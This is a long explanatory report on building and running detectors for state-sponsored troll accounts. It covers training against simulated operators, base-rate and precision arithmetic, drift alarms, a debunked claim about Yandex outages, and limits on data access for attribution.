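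The zero-example score is not a fair test of how X-Troll performs on an unknown campaign. The expert-marked tweets came from the same three campaigns that the team used for testing, so the system had already learned from some of the trolls' writing. The whole dataset has only 358 trolls, 31 of them from the IRA. A detector with expert knowledge of propaganda can also still mistake sincere political writers for trolls. In one reported case, X-Troll flagged a genuine user for writing about geopolitics in abstract terms such as "human civilization".

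Liu, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*, tried to avoid labels altogether by treating trolls as anomalies. They fitted a timing model to all the accounts in a dataset, most of them genuine. The model gives the probability p of an account's sequence of posting times, and unlikely timing suggests a troll. A language model then read each account's posts and posting times and judged whether it belonged to an operation. For an account with M posts, the score is

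exp(−(1/M) log p) × exp(T/β)

T is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the language model's answers point to a troll. The constant β, here 0.5, controls how much those answers count.

The method's F1 averaged 0.68 over five campaigns. A language model used alone did much worse. Liu and colleagues report an average of 0.48 for it, but that includes an F1 of 0.77 for a campaign from the United Arab Emirates, which is impossible given the recall of 0.38 they report for the same campaign. Their other figures imply an average of about 0.41.

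Most of the combined method's success came from timing. On a measure that summarises precision over all thresholds, the timing model alone scored 0.65, and adding the language model raised this to 0.72. Random scores would get 0.23. But the trolls in the data average 410 posts each and the controls 65, because Seckin and colleagues collected controls' posts only from certain days. The timing model may partly be detecting this difference in post counts. The F1 score still depended on labels, because the team chose the threshold that worked best on labelled accounts from the same campaign.

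Language models are hard to test fairly on old campaigns. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120B, which came out in 2025, and its training data probably included news and research about the operations that Twitter exposed in 2018 and 2019. A fair test would use a campaign exposed after the model's training data ends. However, gpt-oss-120B and GPT-4 are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these scores do not show what current models can do.

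### Training against simulated operators

A builder can simulate new trolls instead of waiting for them to appear. Tian and Rizoiu trained a detector against simulated operators that began as copies of archived trolls and then learned to avoid detection, attract reactions or do both. The detector processes an account's history one post at a time and either waits for more posts, flags the account or lets it pass.

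The researchers first ran ten separate training games, each with its own simulated operator and detector. They then tested every operator against all ten detectors and ranked the operators by how often the detectors missed them. Next, they trained a new detector, starting with the operator that was easiest to detect. They added the next operator when the detector's misses and false alarms fell below set limits, or after a maximum time at that level. Throughout, the detector trained most on the operators it missed most often.

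The table compares macro F1 for this detector with three others. All scores come from tests on real archived accounts.

| Test | Trained on 12 archived campaigns | Simulated operators, random order | Simulated operators, easiest first | IOHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Known actor, later | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Unseen actor | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
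| Unseen actor, later | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Training against simulated operators raised the detector's score on unseen actors from 0.62 to 0.81. The gain depended on both the variety and the order of training. Detectors trained in only one game reached at most 0.67, as did a detector trained against the hardest operators first. The advantage over IOHunter is only two points, less than the typical variation between repeated training runs.

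The training probably works by making the detector rely less on the habits that were easiest to spot in the archive. The GRU's accounts retweeted little, like the simulated operators that had learned to evade detection, and posted 87% of their tweets through Twitter's website or web app rather than a scheduling tool. At a 10% false-positive rate, recall on the GRU accounts rose from 42% to 73%. Despite this large gain, if trolls made up 1.4% of accounts, the detector would still flag about 10 genuine users for every GRU troll it caught, down from 17.

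Tian and Rizoiu also trained new simulated operators to evade the finished detectors. The new operators evaded the detector trained on archived accounts 52% to 81% of the time, depending on how they had started, but evaded the one trained on simulated operators only 18% to 23% of the time. Like the earlier simulated operators, they could change only the emotion, type and timing of their posts, so the result doesn't show that the second detector would resist tactics the simulation leaves out.

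### Choosing which new group to test first

A builder who cannot yet retrain may still want to know where the detector is likely to fail. Tian and Rizoiu suggest using the distance they measured between groups of accounts, which they call behavioural distance. For each group of accounts, they train a program to predict the next post's emotion, whether it will be a retweet, and how long the account will wait. They then give two groups' programs the same histories and add up the differences between their predictions:

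distance = average over histories of (difference in emotion + difference in post type + difference in timing)

The first two differences range from 0 to 1. Timing uses a logarithmic scale, so if one group waits 10 minutes and the other waits 100, the difference adds 1.

The calculation doesn't require accounts labeled as troll or genuine, but someone must have already grouped the new accounts, which in practice means an investigator suspects they belong together. A program trained on a random sample of a platform's users would mostly reflect genuine people.

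F1 tended to be lower for pairs that were further apart (a rank correlation of −0.58), but the same groups appear in several of the 18 pairs, so this is weaker evidence than 18 independent comparisons would be. In one exception, the Chinese accounts were further from the GRU's (0.95) than from the IRA's (0.69), yet the detector trained on GRU accounts did slightly better on them, with an F1 of 0.59 compared with 0.55 for the detector trained on IRA accounts.

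The detector's failure on the GRU campaign was more serious because that campaign was similar to the IRA's, at a distance of only 0.42. Even after training on 12 campaigns, the detector missed most GRU accounts at a 10% false-positive rate. The distance measures how much troll campaigns differ from each other, but a detector has to separate trolls from genuine users. The GRU's accounts could resemble both the IRA's and genuine ones, in which case many would fall below a strict threshold.

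A group at a large distance is therefore worth testing early, though a small distance doesn't justify skipping the test. Also measuring the new group's distance from current genuine users might reveal cases like the GRU, but Tian and Rizoiu did not try this.

### Old archives and present operators

The simulated operators in Tian and Rizoiu's study learned from campaigns that Twitter had published by February 2020. The latest test campaigns came out a year later, so the F1 of 0.81 is evidence about operators of that period.

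Operators have since changed how they write. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,646 French articles from a Storm-1516 campaign that investigators exposed in 2025. They found signs that the operators had used language models from the Llama 3 family and possibly from Mistral. The public archive's last release came out in 2021, before these models existed, so none of its campaigns could have used them. The change in writing matters less for Tian and Rizoiu's detector than for most, since removing its text features changed its main scores by at most two points. But the detector also relies on timing, which language-model software can control.

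Simulated operators can move away from archived behaviour, but they then become less realistic. In some games, Tian and Rizoiu penalised operators for departing from the original trolls' habits. Without the penalty, they evaded detection 5 to 8 points more often, but the similarity of their posting sequences to real ones fell from 0.71 to 0.42. The archive cannot show whether the new sequences resemble what real operators do today or something no operator would do.

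Simulating genuine users is harder still. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) used language models to imitate 195 Telegram channels that covered the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts. The simulation followed daily changes in real activity fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86, even through a war it had no data on. But its posts were about 40 times more similar to one another in meaning than the real ones were.

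Antonakaki and Ioannidis then added campaigns written by a language model to both the real and the simulated channels. Among the real channels, detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once the campaigns reworded their messages, dropped their links or spread their messages out over time. A detector that compared meaning across languages still found the loud campaigns but not the quiet ones. Among the simulated channels, every detector failed because genuine channels also seemed to repeat one another.

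Simulated trolls are therefore more useful when combined with data from genuine users. Tian and Rizoiu replayed genuine users' histories as controls. Repeating their training for present-day X would require recent histories, which outsiders can no longer collect cheaply.

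## Running a detector on live traffic

On a live platform, almost every account is genuine and nobody has a list of the trolls, whereas a researcher working with an archive knows which accounts are trolls and decides how many genuine ones to add. The operator of a live detector has to collect accounts, score them, set a threshold, review the flagged accounts, act on some of them, and watch for signs that the detector is getting worse.

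### Collecting the data

Until early 2023, Twitter let approved academics download up to 10 million tweets a month for free. It then ended free research access to its data interface (API), and by that summer a $5,000-a-month plan allowed one million posts a month. Im and colleagues ran their detector on 39,103 accounts. Scoring each account on 200 tweets would require 7.8 million tweets, which would take eight months and cost $40,000 under that plan.

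Some researchers now make do with message counts. In the interview that Jackson and Hendrix published, Patrick Warren said his team's study of Storm-1516 relied mainly on commercial tools that report how many messages contain a given word and provide the full text of only a sample. Counts can show how far a story has spread, but a detector requires data on which accounts posted it, and a coordination network requires the times of the posts.

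At the end of 2022 Twitter also stopped showing which application had sent a post and removed that field from the API. If a detector was trained on the archive with this field, the field would be blank for every current account. The builder has to remove the features that depend on it and retrain, because the model may otherwise treat a blank as informative.

European law has restored some access. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualifying researchers public data for studying systemic risks there, including risks to elections. Researchers at universities and similar bodies can also ask a national regulator to approve access to non-public data, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers'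 access to public data.

These rules suit a study with a defined question better than a permanent monitoring service, and approval for non-public data can take months. Doppelgänger's operators created most of their October 2026 amplifier accounts in under nine hours and finished the main waves of posts within days.

The builder should keep dated copies of the data, whatever its source, because operators delete old posts and rename accounts. When a platform removes an account, other users' reactions to it also become hard to recover.

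### Scoring accounts when trolls are rare

Suppose the detector scores 1,000 accounts, one of which is a troll. At a 10% false-positive rate, Tian and Rizoiu's static detector, the version trained once on 12 archived campaigns, found 90% of the IRA accounts from 2018, many of which it had apparently trained on. The expected results are

true flags = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

false flags = 999 × 0.10 = 99.9

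precision = 0.9 / (0.9 + 99.9) ≈ 0.9%

Precision would be 0.4% for the GRU's accounts, of which the detector found 42%. In the IRA case, the detector would flag 10,080 of 100,000 accounts, and 90 of those flagged would be trolls. At ten minutes per flagged account, an analyst would need 1,680 hours, or about a working year, to review them all.

The rate of one troll in 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows the true share. Im and colleagues used 1.4% and acknowledged that the real figure was hard to know in advance. At 1.4%, the static detector's precision on IRA accounts would be 11%, so it would still flag eight genuine users for every troll.

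A live system also scores the same accounts repeatedly. If a genuine account had a 0.1% chance of a false flag each day, and each day's result were independent, 31% of genuine accounts would be flagged at least once within a year. Scores usually change slowly, so the real figure would be lower, but a year of monitoring can still flag many more genuine accounts than a single measurement of the false-positive rate suggests.

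Tian and Rizoiu's detector stops reading an account once it has flagged or passed it, so it doesn't flag the same account repeatedly. In tests against simulated trolls, the best version took about five steps on average to flag the ones it caught. On a live platform, passing an account permanently would be risky because its owner may later sell it to an operation.

### Choosing a threshold or adding a second test

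If π is the share of trolls, reaching a precision of p requires

false-positive rate = recall × π/(1 − π) × (1 − p)/p

With one troll in 1,000 and a recall of 90%, half the flags will be trolls if the false-positive rate is 0.09%, about 110 times lower than in the example above. For nine flags in ten to be trolls, the false-positive rate has to be 0.01%. Raising the threshold enough to reach that rate would also lower recall, and Tian and Rizoiu's figures do not show by how much.

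A builder can set the false-positive rate without any new troll labels by using a sample of current accounts that are almost all genuine, but the sample has to be large. If a detector flags none of n genuine accounts, the builder can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.09% takes at least 3,300 genuine accounts with no false flags, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000.

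Hidden trolls in that sample also matter at such low rates. If one account in 1,000 is a troll and the detector finds 90% of them, the trolls it finds make up 0.09% of the sample. A builder who set the threshold to flag the top 0.09% of accounts would make it too strict, so somebody has to check the highest-scoring "genuine" accounts by hand.

Adding a second test is usually easier than perfecting the first. In the example, the odds that an account is a troll start at 1 to 999. A flag from the static detector multiplies them by 9 (90% divided by 10%), which gives 1 to 111. Suppose a second test, perhaps one based on a coordination network, keeps 80% of the flagged trolls and 1% of the flagged genuine accounts. This multiplies the odds by another 80, which gives about 1 to 1.4, or a precision of 42%.

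This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. Activists who post constantly about politics may also retweet one another within minutes. If the second test kept 10% of the flagged genuine accounts instead of 1%, precision would be only 7%.

Investigations often start from a tip or a suspicious website. Scoring only the accounts connected to one also improves the odds, because trolls are much more common among them. The table is based on an assumed 50 trolls among 1,000 such accounts, and the rates for the second test are also invented.

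| Method, applied to 1,000 accounts | Trolls present | Trolls flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static detector, GRU accounts | 1 | 0.42 | 99.9 | 0.4% |
| Static detector, IRA accounts | 1 | 0.90 | 99.9 | 0.9% |
| Im and colleagues' detector, IRA accounts | 1 | 0.84 | 3.1 | 21% |
| Static detector plus second test, IRA accounts | 1 | 0.72 | 1.0 | 42% |
| The same two tests after a tip | 50 | 36 | 0.95 | 97% |

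The 21% figure for Im and colleagues' detector depends on the error rates they measured on random Americans still holding. With the GRU's accounts, the two tests after a tip would have 95% precision but find only 17 of the 50 trolls. A second test can remove false alarms but can't recover trolls the first one missed.

### Reviewing flags without knowing the answer

Im and colleagues' study is the best case for using a detector trained on old data. Their detector, trained on the IRA's accounts, had a precision of 78.5% in cross-validation. They ran it on 39,103 accounts that had mentioned at least one of 57 prominent political journalists in late 2018, and it flagged 3.7% of the accounts. Every journalist had been mentioned by at least one flagged account.

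The detector flagged 1,466 of the 39,103 accounts, far more than its known error rate would explain. It had flagged 0.3% of the random Americans used as controls, and at that rate it would have flagged only about 120 accounts here. Either trolls were common among people who wrote to journalists, or the detector made many more mistakes with politically active users. The flagged accounts' two most frequent hashtags were #MAGA and #TrumpResign. A troll operation that posed as both sides would produce that pattern, but so would a detector that wrongly flags committed partisans on both sides.

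Nothing available at the time could establish whether the flagged accounts were trolls. The label "troll" depends on who controls an account, which public posts rarely prove. The IRA knew which accounts it ran, and Twitter could investigate with private login data, but neither had published a list of those still active. By 13 January 2019, Twitter had suspended four of the flagged accounts, and another eight no longer existed. Suspensions were weak evidence, though, because Twitter also suspended ordinary spammers and may have missed some trolls.

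The team therefore relied on three raters and estimated that about 70% of the 50 sampled accounts were likely trolls. That estimate depends on the counting rule, which requires at least two raters to score an account above 3 out of 5. The share is 84% if one such score is enough and 50% if the average score has to exceed 3. The small sample adds an uncertainty of about 13 percentage points either way. The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

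Im and colleagues multiplied 3.7% by 70% to estimate that Russian trolls accounted for 2.6% of the journalists' mentions. But this calculation gives a share of accounts, and the share of mentions could be higher or lower.

The base rate also affects human reviewers. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of flagged trolls and wrongly confirms 10% of flagged genuine users. This reviewer would confirm 81 trolls and 999 genuine users from the static detector's 10,080 flags in the earlier example.

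Human review helps most when it uses evidence the detector did not have. Im and colleagues' raters mostly looked for traits, such as frequent posting, that the detector already had features for. One rater instead searched for the source of a profile picture. The account claimed to be in Brooklyn, but the picture showed a "Brooklyn Bar and Grill" in Iceland. The mismatch could be a joke, but it is evidence independent of the detector's features.

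Mixing unflagged accounts into the queue, as this team did, helps stop reviewers from assuming everything they see is suspicious. But it does little to measure how many trolls the detector missed. If one unflagged account in 1,000 is a troll, a random sample of 50 will contain none 95% of the time.

Reviewers' decisions are also risky as training labels. If reviewers mistake sincere partisans for trolls, a detector retrained on their decisions will flag more partisans, and the reviewers will probably confirm those flags too.

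### Acting on a flag

How certain an analyst needs to be depends on the action. If acting against a genuine user does harm F and leaving a troll alone does harm M, it makes sense to act when the probability that the account is a troll exceeds F/(F + M). A confidential review does a genuine user little harm, so even a low probability can justify one. If wrongly suspending someone does 50 times as much harm as leaving a troll alone, the probability has to exceed 98%.

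Tian and Rizoiu's training scheme gives the detector one point for a correct decision and deducts one for a false alarm and two for a missed troll. A false alarm therefore scores two points less than the right decision, and a miss scores three less. Flagging an account gives the higher expected score when the probability that it is a troll exceeds 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. That threshold is reasonable for a review queue but much too low for suspensions.

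The probability also has to reflect how common trolls are on the platform. A detector trained on equal numbers of trolls and controls starts from even odds, while the live odds in the example are 1 to 999. An account would need a score of about 99.85% for the true probability that it is a troll to be 40%.

Outsiders cannot suspend anyone, but they can harm a genuine user by publicly calling them a foreign troll. Sending a list to the platform is safer because its staff can check private data before acting. DiResta describes this kind of reporting during the 2020 US election, when she helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, a project started by the Stanford Internet Observatory. The State Department's Global Engagement Center sent the project 15 relevant tips. After its own analysis, the project thought nine were worth raising with a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what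 it sent.

Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, has called this arrangement "censorship-by-proxy". DiResta replies that none of the tips included a request to censor anyone. Critics can still argue that a government tip puts pressure on a platform even without a request.

Users also need a way to challenge mistakes. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users in the EU a reason for suspending their accounts and to let them appeal, and software alone may not decide the appeal.

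### Drift alarms

A drift alarm compares recent accounts with those from a reference period and warns the builder when they differ. It needs no labels, so it can respond long before labels for a new campaign arrive. Some alarms monitor the detector's inputs, such as the share of posts containing links, and others monitor its scores.

One common measure for scores is the population stability index, which lenders use to check credit-scoring models. The builder sorts accounts into bands by score and adds up, over all bands,

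(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index below 0.1 means the scores are stable, and one above 0.25 means a major change. Suppose 90% of accounts had low scores last month, 9% medium and 1% high, and this month the shares are 86%, 11% and 3%. The share of high scores has tripled, but the index is only 0.03. When trolls are rare, the builder should therefore track the share of high scores separately.

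The number of accounts the static detector flags hardly depends on the trolls. With one IRA troll per 1,000 accounts, it flags 10.08% of all accounts. If GRU trolls replace the IRA's, recall falls by more than half, but the detector still flags 10.03%. In a weekly sample of 100,000 accounts, chance typically moves that figure by about 0.1 percentage points, twice as much as the switch from IRA to GRU trolls does.

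Drift alarms on a whole platform thus mainly detect changes among genuine users. This is useful because such changes cause the detector to flag genuine users by mistake. In early 2020, an alarm would probably have alerted a builder that the detector was suddenly scoring many posts about a subject absent from its training data. An alarm can also reveal a technical fault, such as the application field going blank. But it can't show whether the new posts come from trolls, and it may not go off when an operator copies genuine users.

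Tian and Rizoiu's behavioural distance also needs no troll labels, but the GRU's accounts showed that a detector can miss trolls even when the distance is small.

To find out whether a detector is missing trolls, a builder needs confirmed examples that the detector did not help find. When another company or a government exposes a campaign, the builder can look up the scores those accounts received beforehand. The 81 China-linked accounts that Meta identified, and that Stanford found still active on X, could have been used this way. A quicker check for false alarms is to review a random sample of flags every week and see whether the share that reviewers confirm is falling.

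### The Yandex claim

An alarm needs a record of how much the signal normally varies and evidence of what a change in it means. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examined a popular claim about Russian trolls in October 2026 that had neither.

Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of Yandex, a Russian technology company, between 7 and 11 October. Less than a day after the last attack, X users were claiming that Russian-run accounts had fallen silent in several Western political communities, including supporters of Donald Trump, Britain's Reform UK and Germany's Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). Six of the most widely shared posts drew 6.3 million views.

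The most cited chart came from Cloudflare Radar, a public dashboard of internet traffic. It showed that by 11 October, automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to 0.4% of its recent peak. The fall was real, but most of that traffic comes from the software that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, and the chart does not count social-media accounts. One version, with 674,000 views, placed Reform UK's logo beside the chart, though it contains no data on the party.

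A Czech member of the European Parliament posted a different chart, in which activity around the AfD fell by 30% and then by 56%. The chart had no platform or source listed. The French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated the claim the next day under a headline about a collapse in pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity.

Graphika checked its own data on the AfD communities:

| | Sunday 4 October | Sunday 11 October | Change |
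|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 42,040 | 40,365 | −4% |
| Active accounts | 1,037 | 1,022 | −1% |

The number of Sunday posts had risen or fallen by as much as 38% from week to week over the previous 11 weeks, so a 4% fall is not evidence of a real decline. None of the communities named in the claims lost its active accounts or heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities.

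These figures rule out the mass disappearance that the posts described, but normal variation would hide the loss of a few trolls who posted less often. To test for that, researchers would need a list of suspected accounts drawn up before the strikes, and would have to compare those accounts' activity during the outage with that of similar genuine users.

The claim also assumed that Russian operations depend on Yandex's data centres, which nobody had shown. The IRA's operation in Ghana, for instance, had run on ordinary phones.

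### Who can see what

Attribution usually requires several kinds of evidence, and no single organisation has them all.

| Observer | What it can see | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | IP addresses, logins, devices, connections between accounts | Activity elsewhere, the identity of the paymaster |
| Outside researchers | Public posts on several platforms, websites, domain records | Login data, affordable access to posts |
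| AI company | Users' prompts, drafts and internal reports | The reach of published posts, work done with other companies' models |
| Government | Intelligence, financial records, seized documents | Private platform data, unless a company shares it or the law compels it |

#### X's takedown of 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts involved in influence operations. Nitzberg (2026), in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, reported that 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, including electricity prices and the strain data centres put on the grid. That is about one account in 1,000, so the headline figure is a poor guide to the size of the data-centre campaign. Zhang (2026), in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks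 Persist*, reported that X did not explain what the rest were doing.

The 200 accounts do not seem to have had much influence. Stan (2026) reported in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that a Clemson University researcher found most of the accounts X blamed had received no engagement. Low engagement is common. According to DiResta, six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterms had posted 705,864 tweets, 84% of which received no likes.

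X said the accounts were trying to manipulate "a legitimate debate" (quoted in TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears*, 2026). Many Americans already shared the accounts' stated worries about data centres, so a detector trained on these 200 accounts and random controls would probably learn to flag real people who complain about their electricity bills.

Outsiders can't build even that detector or check X's conclusion without the accounts' posts. DiResta points out that technical signals may show that a network operates from China but not who runs it or whether the government directs it. When Twitter shared its data, outside analysis supported the company's description of some networks but not others.

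#### OpenAI's reports

An AI company can see work that never appears on a platform. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that had used ChatGPT, one from Russia and one from Iran.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Its local employees apparently did not know who they worked for, and much of what it published was their own research. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). But they used it mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*,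 2026).

According to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026), those internal reports exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. A troll-account detector would have had little chance of finding these campaigns, because the employees were real people who believed in their work.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also produced batches of social-media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. A detector might have caught the accounts behind the comments, but it would have missed the articles, which probably reached far more people.

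Two months before X's announcement, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described an operation that posted about data centres. Its operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several platforms. They also had it edit work reports, and CyberScoop reported that one of these set the aim of keeping accounts active by "anticipating platform enforcement". This is unusually direct evidence that operators plan for detection. It is unclear whether any of these accounts were among X's 200.

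Internal reports can be unreliable, since staff have reasons to impress their managers. *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) says that OpenAI revised its rating of an earlier Russian campaign after France's Viginum and independent researchers showed that the campaign's "partnerships" were probably fictional. The same operators had used other companies' tools to make videos. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no prompts for any AI company to find.

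AI companies also depend on leads from others. OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) describes Chinese accounts that posted on both sides of divisive American issues. OpenAI found them after a tip from Meta.

#### The closure of US monitoring bodies

Governments have supplied many such leads, including the FBI tip that prompted Facebook's investigation of PeaceData. The United States has since closed several of the offices that produced these leads. The FBI disbanded its Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. Congress let the Global Engagement Center's mandate expire in December 2024, and the State Department shut its successor four months later. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that had published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and covert operations since 2019, ended that work in 2024.

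Supporters of the closures argue that these bodies encouraged platforms to suppress Americans' opinions. DiResta argues that they mostly exposed foreign operations, and that X's announcement showed officials now welcoming the same kind of work. The closures leave anyone running a detector with fewer people outside the platforms who can supply tips, check an attribution or confirm a flagged account.

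Some monitoring continues. US intelligence agencies reportedly tracked Doppelgänger before the 2026 midterms, and Viginum still investigates foreign campaigns aimed at France. But detector builders can't get labelled accounts from secret intelligence findings, and even a public report may describe a campaign without listing its accounts.
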